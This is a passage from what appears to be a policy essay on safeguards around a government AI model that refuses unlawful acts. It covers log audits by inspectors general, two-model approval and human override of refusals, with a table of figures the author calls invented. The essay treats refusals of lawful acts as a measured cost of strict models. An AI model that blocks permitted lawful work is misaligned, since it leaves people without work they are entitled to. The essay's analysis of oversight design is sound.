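One protection that does not depend on the model's own judgement is an outside audit of the system's logs. Existing law may not require an agency to keep all of those logs, since the National Archives advised in August 2026 that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Someone with access must also check what is recorded. The developer cannot see the risk scores in Claude Gov, so they help only if an inspector general or someone else with access looks at them.

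Requiring approval from two independent models would catch more unlawful acts but also block more lawful ones. If both models are as strict as the one above and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of unlawful acts pass, and lawful acts pass 90 per cent of the time instead of 95. An agency would have to choose models that really differ. Hegseth's rule makes this harder in defence, because every supplier has to accept the same term on how its models may be used.

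A person could review the model's refusals to catch the wrong ones, reading its reasons and deciding whether to override it. How well this works depends on the reviewer. The table covers the strict model, on the assumption that the reviewer wrongly upholds 5 per cent of its refusals of lawful acts.

| When the model refuses | Unlawful acts that pass | Lawful acts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal is final | 10% | 95% |
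| An official can override it, and has a 30% chance of refusing an unlawful act | 73% | Almost 100% |
| The same official, with fear of dismissal cutting that chance to 10% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| An official whom the model's written reasons make 80% likely to refuse | 28% | Almost 100% |

A strict AI model is a weak check if the official who can overrule it can be fired at will, because an appointee only has to pressure her. An official who has job protection and takes the model's warning seriously stops most unlawful acts and allows nearly all lawful ones. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that job protection could become more valuable when AI does the first review, because the outcome then depends heavily on the few people who can overrule it. Many of the jobs that might include this power are on the June 2026 list.

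Congress could strengthen her position by requiring the system to send a copy of each refusal and each override to the agency's inspector general. Claude's constitution rules out only unauthorised reporting, so a model that follows it could send these copies. The inspector general would need enough staff to read the reports and some protection against dismissal.
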